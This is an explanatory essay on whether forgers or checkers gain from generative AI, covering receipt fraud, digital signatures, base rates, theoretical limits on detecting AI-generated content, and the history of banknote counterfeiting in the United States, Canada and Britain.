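# Forgery and Verification Under AI: Which Side Gains, and Where

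## Forging, checking and what it means for one side to win

Forgery is making or altering an item so that people will take it for something it is not. Verification is deciding whether to accept an item as genuine, as bank tellers, border officers, editors, courts, teachers and software all do. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, has made many kinds of forgery and many kinds of checking easier. Which side gains depends on the item, how the checker (the person, institution or program that decides) examines it, and what counts as a gain.

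In a simple case, an employee photographs a restaurant receipt and sends the picture to an employer for reimbursement. A forger needs an image that passes for such a photograph, with a plausible date and a total that adds up. Until recently that took photo-editing skill or a paid online service, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). The British accountants' institute ICAEW warned in *Expenses fraud* (2025) that free AI tools now let anyone fabricate convincing evidence of expenses in seconds.

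Besides examining the picture, the employer can ask for the paper slip, look for the payment in the company's card records, check a code that only the restaurant's till could have produced, or call the employee and ask about the meal. A better picture doesn't help the forger pass any of these other checks.

A paper receipt and a photograph of one are also different kinds of evidence. The receipt is an object with a particular paper, ink and age, and anyone who wants a second one has to get the materials again. The photograph is a file, and every copy of a file is identical to the first, so a laboratory has no original to examine. A lot of ordinary business that once relied on the object now relies on the file. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists passports, cheques, receipts and damaged cars among the things companies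 now accept as pictures. A company that accepts the picture saves time but gives up every test that needs the object. Digital data can, however, carry a code that ties them to whoever issued them, which ink and paper alone cannot do.

### Five ways to check

Content inspection means judging an item only by what it shows or says. A clerk does this when examining a typeface, and so does a program that scores an image for signs of AI. To get past inspection, a forger needs only an item that looks or reads well enough to pass, which generative AI can supply. How far inspection can succeed, even in principle, is a mathematical question.

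Physical examination tests an object's paper, ink, pigment, age and structure. The forger needs the right materials, the skill to work them and, for an old painting, a way to account for a few centuries of ageing. An image generator may help with the design but doesn't supply the materials. Insurers can do the equivalent by visiting the damaged house or demanding original documents by post, and Debevoise recommends both.

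In a record look-up, the checker compares the item with a record held by someone other than the presenter. The forger then needs a matching entry, and usually has to corrupt or break into the institution that keeps the record to get one. Croatia's tax system works this way. A presentation in the Czech Ministry of Finance's *Fiscalization technical aspects* (2015) explains that the central system gives every receipt a unique number at the moment of sale, and that both citizens and officials can look it up. Fiscal Solutions' *Verification of invoices via QR code in Croatia* describes a phone app that looks up a receipt by scanning it. Look-up fails where no record exists, as with a cash purchase at a market stall, and it repeats any errors in the record.

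A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Forging one requires the key or a flaw in the mathematics behind it.

A live challenge requires someone to do something they could not have prepared in advance, such as turn their head on camera or explain an essay aloud, so a forger must produce the right response on the spot. Debevoise suggests a video call in which the insurer's adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. After content inspection, this method is probably the most exposed to further progress in AI, because software that can generate a convincing response quickly enough leaves the checker judging by appearances again.

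In practice, checks often mix these methods. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, pointed out that a fabricated video may be exposed as fake because the politician in it was abroad that day, or because footage from another angle contradicts it. Both checks are loose forms of record look-up, and they work however realistic the video is.

### How a digital signature works

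The signer's software creates two linked keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a document, the software reduces it to a short digest, then combines the digest with the secret key to produce the signature. The checker feeds the document, the signature and the public key into a program, which reports whether they match. If someone changes even one figure in the document after signing, the digest changes and the check fails. Anyone can use the public key to test a signature, but there is no known practical way to make one with that key alone. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, sets out this procedure and adds that the system's security depends on keeping the secret key secret.

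Tills in Austria have also had to sign receipts since April 2017, using a private key belonging to the business, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Cash Register and Receipt Issuing Obligation*. The business buys its signing unit from an authorised provider of certificates, which are used to confirm who owns a key. Without certificates or something similar, a checker could tell that a receipt had been signed with a key, but not whose key it was.

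According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the checker that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. A signed statement can still be false, as when a dishonest restaurant signs a receipt for a meal that nobody ate. A thief who steals a key can also sign anything its owner could.

AI can also help attack the mathematics behind signatures. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no system in everyday use depended on. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no scheme, so it is unclear how far signatures are affected. They described no immediate threat to the public, and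 they excluded NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and include two signature schemes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency wants operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods sooner. Signatures therefore remain the strongest of the five methods against a forger who has only a good image generator, provided institutions replace old schemes in time.

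### Four meanings of winning

People who argue over whether forgers or checkers are winning often have different measures in mind.

One measure is whether anybody can tell the best fake from the real thing. Leibowicz and her co-authors treat detection as a game in which the advantage can pass back and forth. The game ends only when synthetic video becomes indistinguishable from unmodified video, at least by traces in the video itself. On the evidence they had at the end of 2020, that had not happened. This measure attracts the most attention, but I think it is the least useful for an employer, because a flawless picture of a fake receipt still has no matching entry in the card records.

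Comparing costs gives a different answer, because a forger pays only for the fakes, while a checker pays to examine every item, including the genuine ones. If one receipt in 10,000 is fake and each check costs one cent, the checker spends $100 for every fake that arrives. That is roughly the average value of the AI-made fake receipts in PYMNTS's report. Even a cheap check can therefore cost as much as the fraud it stops, although it may still pay for itself by discouraging people from trying.

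An accounts department may care more about what share of the items it accepts are fake. That share depends on how many people attempt fraud and how good their fakes are. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025, but by mid-May 2026, 70.8% of the fakes it flagged were AI-made. Yet Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes the company's co-founder as saying that fakes of all kinds remain "an extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit.

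The last measure is whether people still believe genuine items. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that as fakes spread, people can more easily dismiss authentic evidence as fabricated. Someone who does this gains what is called the liar's dividend, without forging anything. Checkers can also reject genuine items by being too strict. An insurer that rejects every doubtful photograph will pay very few fraudulent claims but will also turn away honest customers, which is why Debevoise warns insurers against overcorrecting.

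### When fakes are rare

The base rate is the share of fakes among the items that reach a check, and it strongly affects how likely a warning from the check is to be correct. Suppose a check is right 99% of the time on fakes and genuine items alike, and it examines a million items, of which one in 10,000 is fake.

| | Flagged as fake | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 99 | 1 | 100 |
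| Genuine items | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All items | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1%, so the check is a very poor basis for accusing anyone. It is still very reliable for accepting items, since only one of the nearly one million it accepts is fake.

The general rule, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives for AI-image detectors, uses three numbers: the base rate (b), the share of fakes caught (d), and the false-positive rate (f), which is the share of genuine items wrongly flagged.

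Share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on f. Raising the catch rate in the example from 99% to 100% adds only one correct flag. For even half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and the argument applies unchanged to forgery.

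Some real base rates are very low. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) ran a detector over about 15 million Twitter profile pictures and classified 0.052% of them as AI-made. Fakes may be common elsewhere, and there the same tool's flags are much more likely to be right. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays come from AI, about 16% of its flags are right, but if half of them do, 95% of its flags are right.

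An imperfect check is still useful. In the table, the flagged pile is a hundred times smaller than the original and its share of fakes is about a hundred times higher, so an employer could look up every flagged receipt in the card records. Problems arise when someone treats a flag as proof that a receipt is fake.

### What AI changes, and what the evidence can show

Ferrara describes how AI lets forgers work faster, at lower cost and with less skill, so that one person can produce thousands of variants. Checkers get some of the same benefits. The expenses company SAP Concur runs more than 80 million AI-assisted compliance checks a month, PYMNTS reports, and no staff of clerks could match that. But the benefits vary across the five methods. Wider access to detection software makes the software easier to evade, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the detection dilemma. Matching receipts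 to card records doesn't have this weakness, and automation makes it cheaper.

Ferrara concludes that institutions should stop relying on whether an item looks authentic and instead trust the process that produced and delivered it. That seems right for payments and official documents, though he concedes that people without verified identities, specialised tools or a lawyer may find it harder to prove honest claims.

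The available kinds of evidence cover different parts of the question of how far any of this has happened. Theoretical results can show, under certain assumptions, what no checker could do by inspecting content, but not how close today's forgers come to that limit. Official counts, the best of which cover counterfeit banknotes, track a whole country or currency over many years, but they exclude fakes that nobody caught and rarely isolate one cause.

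Controlled tests use items whose origin the experimenters know, so they can measure both missed fakes and false alarms. The experimenters also choose the proportion of fakes, which can affect the scores. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of 36 image detectors, 79% of the images are fake by design, so a program that called everything fake would be 79% accurate. The ranking of two detectors can also reverse when fakes are rarer than in the test. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that if 1% of items were fake, about 57% of one detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% for a combined system whose false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

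Laboratory studies and case reports can explain in detail how a particular fake failed or succeeded, but published cases are seldom typical. Audits of systems in use test whether safeguards such as signatures and watermarks work on real websites with real users, rather than whether their design is sound. Market studies examine behaviour, such as whether employers pay less attention to a well-written application once anyone can produce one. They come closest to measuring whether people still believe genuine items, but wages and hiring also change for reasons unrelated to forgery.

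## Theory: how far a fake can be told from its content alone

Before most people had used an image generator, *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2019) predicted that the automated detection of fake video would be "a losing battle or at best a stalemate" in the long run. Developers can retrain a generator against any new detector, so the flaws that the detector exploits tend to disappear from later fakes. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, wrote that if both sides have enough data and computing power, the fakes end up following the same distribution as the real items. Any given item is then as likely to turn up among the fakes as among the real ones, and the detector does no better than chance.

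Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of that endpoint in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*. Suppose a picture has probability p of appearing among real pictures and q among generated ones. The best guess is "real" if p times the share of real pictures in the pile is larger than q times the share of fakes, and "fake" if it is smaller. If p equals q for every picture, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class. When real and fake pictures are equally common, that rule is right half the time. If one receipt in 10,000 is fake, the rule is right 99.99% of the time but misses every fake.

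### Measuring the difference

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). To calculate it, take the difference in probability for each possible item, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. Suppose that receipt photographs come in only three kinds:

| | Among real photographs | Among fakes |
|---|---|---|
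| Creased | 70% | 20% |
| Flat | 20% | 20% |
| Blurred | 10% | 60% |

The differences are 50, 0 and 50 percentage points, so TV is 0.5. The best detector labels creased receipts real and blurred ones fake, and it can label flat ones either way. If it labels them real, it correctly labels 90% of the real photographs and 60% of the fakes. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 75%.

The same reasoning works for any pair of distributions. With equal numbers, the best detector's accuracy is half the sum, over all items, of the larger of the two probabilities. The larger of two numbers a and b is ½(a + b + |a − b|), and each distribution adds up to 1, so:

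Best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, even the best possible detector is right only 60% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* derives the same limit in terms of errors and points out that better software can approach it but never pass it, because the item doesn't contain the information needed to do better.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, set a limit on another common measure of detectors, the area under the ROC curve. Most detectors give each item a score, and the checker flags items that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. The ROC curve plots the share of fakes caught, d, against the false-positive rate, f, at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, counting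 ties as half. The area is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

TV is also the largest gap there can be between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions, and "the detector flags this item" is such an event. So d can exceed f by at most TV. The highest curve that this allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line and stops at 1. The area beneath it gives the bound:

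Area under the ROC curve ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Best accuracy, equal numbers | Upper limit on the area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.994 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

A detector that knows both distributions can attain the accuracy figures. The areas are upper limits, which only some pairs of distributions reach. In the receipt example, the best possible area is 0.80, below the limit of 0.875.

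To catch 90% of AI-written texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to be at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues included this case because plagiarism accusations require a low rate of false alarms. AI text can therefore be quite unlike human text overall and still be too similar for a detector to support fair accusations.

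### Do better generators close the gap?

The pessimistic argument depends on TV falling as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption, and they found some support for it. In artificial text simple enough to calculate TV exactly, larger models came closer to the original. They also compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. To make the calculation manageable, they replaced each word or word fragment with one of five group labels. The estimated TV fell as the models grew, but the grouping hides most of the differences between texts, so the true distances may be far larger.

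Aczel and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested how the difficulty of detecting generated images depends on the kind of picture. They took 19 sets of images, including handwritten digits, street signs, medical scans and food, and trained a separate generator on each. They then trained six detectors per set to tell its real images from the generated ones. Four were small networks built for the purpose, and two used a larger network already trained on ordinary photographs. The team measured each set's complexity by how poorly its images compressed as image files.

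| Image sets, by complexity | Accuracy averaged over six detectors | Accuracy of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Four simplest | 76–82% | 94–99% |
| Five in the middle | 95–99% | 99.8–100% |
| Ten most complex | 80–94% | 97–100% |

The team's explanation is that a generator can learn simple images almost perfectly and that the variety in complex images hides its mistakes, so its errors stand out most in images of medium complexity. That fits the averages, but the drop in accuracy on complex images comes mostly from the weaker detectors. On photographs of food, the smallest detector was right 58% of the time and the best one 99.9%. The four simplest sets are all greyscale, so colour may account for part of the pattern.

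On one set of medical scans, detection also improved as the images grew from 32 to 128 pixels across, because the generator reproduced fine detail poorly. This may not hold for video. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people got better at spotting fakes as resolution rose, but most automated detectors did not.

These images were all tiny, and the generators were small models built for the experiment. Each detector also trained on output from the same generator it was tested against, which a checker can seldom arrange. Even so, the best detector scored at least 93.8% on every set, in a paper that calls the arms race unwinnable.

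A detector's accuracy also gives a lower bound on TV. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that if a detector is right a fraction *a* of the time on equal numbers of each class, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, looked for some aspect of generated images that matched real ones. They blurred, cropped and shrank both kinds and trained new detectors on each version. With faces shrunk from 256 to 16 pixels across, the best detectors were still right 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the generator, so TV was roughly 0.5 or more. Accuracy approached chance only when very little of the picture was left.

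Their generators were old by 2026 standards. On faces made by the more recent Gemini 3, general-purpose AI models averaged only 50.4%, according to *Beyond Generation* (2026). But those models had no special training for the task, and their failure doesn't prove that TV is small, since a better detector might succeed. High accuracy can also mislead, because subject matter or file compression can separate the real images in a test set from the fake ones while revealing little about who or what made them, as *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) warns. Nobody has a reliable estimate of TV for the best current generators and ordinary photographs.

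### Many items from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a forger who produces many items may still be detectable even if the TV for each one is low. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2, and a checker who sees one post will be right 60% of the time. If an account's posts are either all machine-written or all human-written, and are independent of one another, the checker can judge the account by whether most of its posts contain the phrase. This gives about 85% accuracy with 25 posts and about 98% with 100.

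As long as TV is above zero, a checker can make detection as reliable as they like by examining enough items. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of items needed rises with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples that number. Items that repeat one another add less evidence, so the checker needs more of them.

The team also tried this on real text. With a simple detector, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.73 for one passage to 0.97 for two. If the detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the area to only about 0.81, so the way the team built the pairs may have contributed to the gain.

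Their ideal detector knows both distributions exactly, but a real checker has only known examples of each. Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, worked out how the number of known examples trades off against the number of items to judge for several broad families of distributions. A checker with the minimum number of items to judge needs enough known examples to reconstruct both distributions closely. With more items, it needs far fewer examples. A prolific account therefore gives the checker more evidence and reduces the number of known examples it needs, provided the account's owner doesn't mix machine-written posts with their own.

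None of this helps an insurer who receives one photograph of a dented car and has no second item to compare it with. A single item can still hold more evidence if it is a longer essay or a sharper picture. Having only one item also limits watermark detection. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) reports much better detection over a batch of images than for a single one.

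### When one success is enough

Repeated attempts can also favour the forger. If each of 100 independent fakes has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Goodfellow notes that the average number of tries needed for one success is one divided by the chance of success, or 100 in this case. He adds that a forger who finds one fake that passes can spread it widely, and that people may believe it more readily because a detector has approved it. A detector that is 99% accurate on randomly chosen images may therefore offer little protection against someone who chooses which image to release.

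This calculation assumes the fakes are independent, and they often aren't. If all 100 come from the same generator and share a flaw that the detector recognises, they will all fail. In the extreme case where they pass or fail as a group, the chance that any get through stays at 1%.

The forger must also be able to keep trying. Goodfellow contrasts anonymous uploads, where failure has no penalty, with a guarded building where a camera checks each visitor's face and a failed attempt may end in arrest. An insurer who investigates a claimant after the first suspicious photograph is closer to the guarded building. If a forger has only one chance to submit, having one good fake among 100 doesn't help unless the forger knows which one it is.

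Some frauds succeed only if every fake passes. An employee who submits 100 false receipts, each with a 99% chance of passing, has a 37% chance of never being caught, again assuming the results are independent. Selection helps people who need a single success, such as someone spreading one damaging picture of a politician, much more than people who cheat a little every week.

### Tighter limits from 2026

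The 2023 bounds compare one known distribution of genuine items with one known distribution of fakes. In practice, a teacher doesn't know how each particular student writes. Garland works out how this affects false positives. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI system that TV is only 0.05 for each of them, and a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays. Since d can exceed f by at most TV, the detector must flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays. The false-positive rate across the whole student body is therefore at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students.

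If the university insists on a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every individual student, the detector can catch no more than 6% of AI-written essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument is still worrying for teachers because it holds even if AI doesn't improve, as long as some honest people write the way current systems do.

Forgers can also alter an image after generating it. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves that the best separation any checker can guarantee between real and fake images equals the smallest total variation distance (TV) the forger can achieve between them by altering the fakes. A detector's score on unaltered fakes may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do against a determined forger.

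A forger may not even need a small TV distance. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) built a procedure that predicts a stream of outcomes, such as the next word in a text or tomorrow's rainfall. They proved that, over a long enough run, no test in a class fixed beforehand can distinguish its simulated outcomes from the actual ones. The two distributions need not be close overall, so a test outside the class might still tell them apart. The procedure is far from a method for producing convincing photographs, and it has to keep seeing real outcomes as it runs. But the result shows that the TV formula, which describes the best conceivable detector, can overstate how well a checker can do when its tests are limited and known.

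*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) found, in a related setting, that a generator needs at least comparable computing power to the tests it is meant to fool. This result may offer checkers some reassurance.

### From the limit to practice

Aczel and colleagues conclude that detectors will probably lose in the end. Their proof covers only the case where generated content exactly matches the distribution of real content, and it gives no reason to expect generators to reach that point by any particular date. The total variation (TV) bounds cover inexact matches, and they show that detection gets worse well before TV reaches zero. How quickly it gets worse has to be measured by experiment, and the experiments so far don't settle it.

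A forger also usually wants something more specific than a typical item. A generator that matched real receipts perfectly would produce plausible receipts, but the cheating employee needs one for a particular restaurant, date and sum. That claim is false however good the picture is, and a checker may be able to test it against other facts.

The other assumption is that the checker sees only the content. Suppose fake receipts are perfect, so that TV for the pictures alone is 0, but an employer also looks for each payment in the company's card records. If 98% of genuine receipts and 1% of fakes have a matching entry, TV for the record check is 0.97, and the same formula gives a best accuracy at equal numbers of 98.5%, up from 50%. Goodfellow allowed for such additional evidence in 2019, when he suggested that cameras could sign genuine footage. Boneh and colleagues made the same suggestion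 that year but warned that signing would be hard to organise.

Asking questions can raise TV too. *Who Wrote This?* extends the formula to a conversation in which each question may depend on the previous answers. The limit still holds for any given way of questioning, but the questioner can choose the one that best separates the two kinds of respondent. A student who wrote an essay can probably explain why it includes a certain example, while one who didn't may struggle, at least without live help from an AI system.

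## Official counts: banknotes before and after cheap digital printing

Colour copiers, scanners and inkjet printers automated one kind of forgery decades before software could generate pictures on request. Forging banknotes had once required printing skill and a heavy press, but now anyone with a home computer could do it. Police forces and central banks count the fakes they find by year and denomination, so there is an unusually full record of how counterfeiting changed.

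Notes also suit economic analysis because each has a known value and whoever holds a fake when it is detected bears the loss. According to the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), no central bank reimburses people who accept a fake, because all of them expect reimbursement to encourage more counterfeiting.

### Forgers choose quality, checkers choose effort

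Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, built a model in which forgers decide how good to make their notes and everyone else decides how carefully to check a note before accepting it. The chance of spotting a fake rises with the checker's effort and falls with the fake's quality. If a fake is twice as good, checkers need twice the effort to have the same chance of spotting it.

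A person loses money on a fake only if someone hands them one, they miss it, and the next person to receive it catches it. They therefore choose their effort to keep this total as low as possible:

Cost of checking = effort + κ × (1 − v) × δ × Δ

κ is the share of notes on offer that are fake, δ is the chance that the next recipient catches a fake, and Δ is the note's face value. Suppose one $20 note in 10,000 is fake and the next recipient catches half of all fakes. A cashier who never checks loses a tenth of a cent per note on average. At a wage of $15 an hour, that loss equals the pay for about a quarter of a second of checking.

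A fake that nobody ever notices is as good as real money, which is why δ matters. The more carefully other people check their notes, the more carefully each person has to check. Quercioli and Smith call this the hot potato game.

The forger prints x notes and gets a share of them, f, into circulation. That share falls as v rises. Quality costs c, and the forger also expects to pay a legal penalty, ℓ, sooner or later:

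Forger's profit = f × x × Δ − c − ℓ

Anyone can take up counterfeiting, so new forgers arrive as long as profit is above zero. More fakes then circulate, people look harder and fewer fakes pass, until there is no profit left. At that point:

Share of fakes that pass = cost per note ÷ face value

The cost per note includes the expected punishment.

This is why people check more valuable notes more carefully. If they gave a $100 note only the glance they give a $5 note, forging hundreds would be very profitable, and more people would do it until there was reason to look harder. The number of fakes settles at the level that makes the necessary checking worthwhile. In the model, counterfeiting never disappears from notes that are worth forging, because people who never met a fake would stop checking. Forgers leave notes of very low value alone because the proceeds wouldn't cover the expected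 penalty.

In the simplest case, every fake costs the same to produce and pass, say $3. A fake $5 then has to pass 60% of the time to break even, while a fake $10 has to pass only half as often, or 30% of the time. Real forgers, however, vary the quality of their fakes. The table applies the simple rule to American notes, starting from the $5, and compares the results with the shares implied by Quercioli and Smith's figures for 1995 to 2008. "Passed" notes are fakes found after they entered circulation, and "seized" notes are fakes that police confiscated before they did. The figures leave out fakes from Colombia.

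| Note | Share that would pass at fixed quality | Actual share: passed ÷ (passed + seized) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 67% | 67% |
| $10 | 34% | 60% |
| $20 | 17% | 47% |
| $50 | 7% | 38% |
| $100 | 3% | 36% |

Fake $100 notes passed about ten times as often as the simple rule predicts. Quercioli and Smith attribute this to forgers putting more work into valuable notes. But fake hundreds passed less often than fake fives, so closer scrutiny more than offset the better quality.

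They found another sign that people barely look at small notes. Commercial banks send worn and surplus notes to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and everyone else has already missed any fakes among them. The Federal Reserve's share of all the fakes found was highest for the $1 note, even though low-value fakes are the crudest and few should get that far. Its share fell steadily up to the $50 and rose again at the $100, perhaps because commercial banks miss more of the high-quality fakes of that note.

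### What cheap printing did to American notes

Everyone in the United States who seizes or finds a counterfeit note has to hand it to the Secret Service, the agency that investigates counterfeiting. Quercioli and Smith used its records of 8.5 million passed and 5.6 million seized notes from 1995 to 2004. Digital methods took over the smaller denominations within a few years:

| Note | Digitally made share of passed fakes, 1995 | 1998 | 2004 |
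|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25% | 85% | 98% |
| $10 | 4% | 85% | 98% |
| $20 | 14% | 88% | 98.5% |
| $50 | 31% | 85% | 87% |
| $100 | 12% | 53% | 55% |

The digital share of counterfeit $100 notes levelled off at around half. Forgers of the most valuable note had the most to gain from older methods, which cost more but gave better results.

In 1970 police seized most of the counterfeit money they discovered before it reached the public, but by the early 2000s most was found only after it had been passed. The ratio of seized to passed notes fell by 90% after 1970, while the passed rate, which is the number of fakes found in circulation divided by the number of genuine notes, rose by 75%. For $5, $10 and $20 notes, the ratio of seized to passed notes fell by 80% between 1995 and 1998 alone.

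Even though counterfeiters had almost completely changed how they made most fakes, only about one American note in 10,000 was fake. The public lost about $80 million to counterfeits in 2011, more than twice as much as in 2003. One possible reason fakes stayed rare, based on the model, is that people had more to gain from checking their notes as fakes became more common.

In the model, when forging gets cheaper, fakes become better and more numerous, and people have to put more effort into checking. When checking gets easier, people catch a larger share of fakes with less effort, forgers invest less in quality, and fakes become rarer. AI can make forging cheaper and checking easier at the same time, and the model alone doesn't show which effect will be larger.

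Quercioli and Smith attribute the fall in the seizure ratio to cheap digital printing, but this explanation fits the model a little awkwardly. In the model, the share of fakes that pass equals the cost per note, including the risk of punishment, divided by its face value. If a larger share passes, each fake must therefore cost its maker more. That could happen if forgers responded to cheap printers by spending much more on quality, or if they printed fewer notes at a time, so that each note carried more of the expected penalty. Smaller print runs would also leave police fewer large stockpiles to seize. The model holds the size of a run fixed, so it can't test this second explanation, but recent Canadian figures give it some support.

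### Canada's surge and retreat

Canada introduced multicoloured notes between 1970 and 1976, one denomination at a time. The passed rate for each fell by 93% to 99%, according to Quercioli and Smith. Anyone could check the colours at a glance, and forgers then had no cheap way to reproduce them. Canada instead became a centre for counterfeiting American notes, which were still a single colour, according to *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), a report by the RCMP, Canada's federal police.

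Better colour copiers ended this protection in the 1990s. The Bank of Canada had prepared for them by adding a colour-shifting foil patch to its notes, starting in 1986. The patch worked for about a decade, until forgers learned to imitate it. Home computers, image software and inkjet printers then gave many more people the means to forge notes.

People passed 21,200 fake Canadian notes in 1992, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting*. The Bank's *Annual Report 2006* lists 552,700 for 2004, which was 470 for every million genuine notes by the RCMP's figures. Inkjet printers made 81% of the fakes found that year, and copiers and other toner-based machines made another 18%, according to the RCMP's *Currency Counterfeiting Statistics*.

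Technology wasn't the only cause. In 2001 the Bank of Canada issued new $5 and $10 notes with few security features, and forgers quickly began copying them. By 2004 the $10 was the second most commonly faked note, after the $20. A small number of people could also affect the national total. Fakes linked to a single investigation in British Columbia, which involved more than 115 suspects, made up about a fifth of the value of all fakes passed or seized in Canada in 2004.

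The rate then fell to 326 per million in 2005 and 221 in 2006. By 2010 it was 35, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2021). In its 2006 report, the Bank mainly credited more secure notes, which it had begun issuing in 2004, and police who broke up several counterfeiting operations. It added that courts had become less lenient and that retailers were checking notes better.

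The RCMP listed much the same causes, along with a boom in credit and debit card fraud. In Edmonton, where counterfeiting had halved since 2005, criminals seemed to be moving into card fraud. Some of the fall in counterfeiting therefore probably came from criminals switching to another kind of fraud rather than from better checking.

In 2007 the RCMP wrote that the new notes' security features had also eliminated "the hobbyists", but that well-financed professionals had found ways to copy them. Forgers with ordinary equipment went on copying the older notes, which were still in use. An issuer therefore gets the full benefit of a redesign only once the old notes are out of circulation. By the end of 2006, the new series made up an estimated 87% of the notes in active circulation, excluding the $5, which the Bank had only just upgraded.

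### The power to redesign the genuine item

Most checkers can't change the total variation distance between genuine items and fakes, but the issuer of a banknote can increase it by changing the genuine item. A holographic stripe or a colour-shifting thread costs the issuer little per note and a forger much more. Economists call such a feature a costly signal.

The effect of a redesign is hard to isolate in a national total because other things change at the same time. The Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* attributes the fall in British counterfeits since 2019 to tougher polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, police action and the move to electronic payments. The counts for each denomination help to separate these causes, because the Bank replaced its notes at different times. A new £10 note should mainly affect counterfeit £10 notes, whereas fewer cash payments should affect every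 denomination.

The Bank issued £8.2 billion of £10 notes and destroyed £7.8 billion in the financial year 2017/18, which amounts to replacing nearly all of them. It did much the same with the £20 in 2020/21, and with most £50 notes over the following two years. These are the counterfeits it received, in thousands:

| Note | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
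| £10 | 43 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| £20 | 403 | 434 | 405 | 159 | 90 | 198 | 115 |
| £50 | 33 | 38 | 46 | 23 | 34 | 21 | 6 |

Fake £10 notes fell by more than 80% in 2018, while fakes of the other two notes became slightly more common. This is good evidence that replacing a note reduces forgery of it. The later falls are harder to interpret because the pandemic began in 2020, and fake £50 notes halved that year even though the £50 had not been replaced. Fake £10s had also fallen from 249,000 in 2013 to 23,000 in 2016, before the Bank replaced the note.

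Redesigning banknotes costs a lot compared with the fraud it prevents. The Bank of Canada spent about $29 million developing and issuing the series that helped end the surge, and its total spending on currency rose from $66 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2006. That increase was more than four times the face value of all the fakes passed in 2004, although some of it went to things unrelated to counterfeiting. Canada's later polymer notes cost 23 cents each, compared with 10 cents for paper notes, but they last about four times as long, so they are cheaper per year of use. Businesses also spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines to the polymer notes.

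On direct costs alone, then, the checkers did badly. But forgery can also make people distrust genuine notes, and preventing that is worth more to a central bank than the face value of the fakes. In 2001 a counterfeiting operation in Windsor, Ontario, put about 63,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. Only about four $100 notes in 10,000 were fake, but 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montreal put up signs refusing all of them, so nearly every note they turned away was genuine. Many shops and restaurants were still refusing $100 notes five years later.

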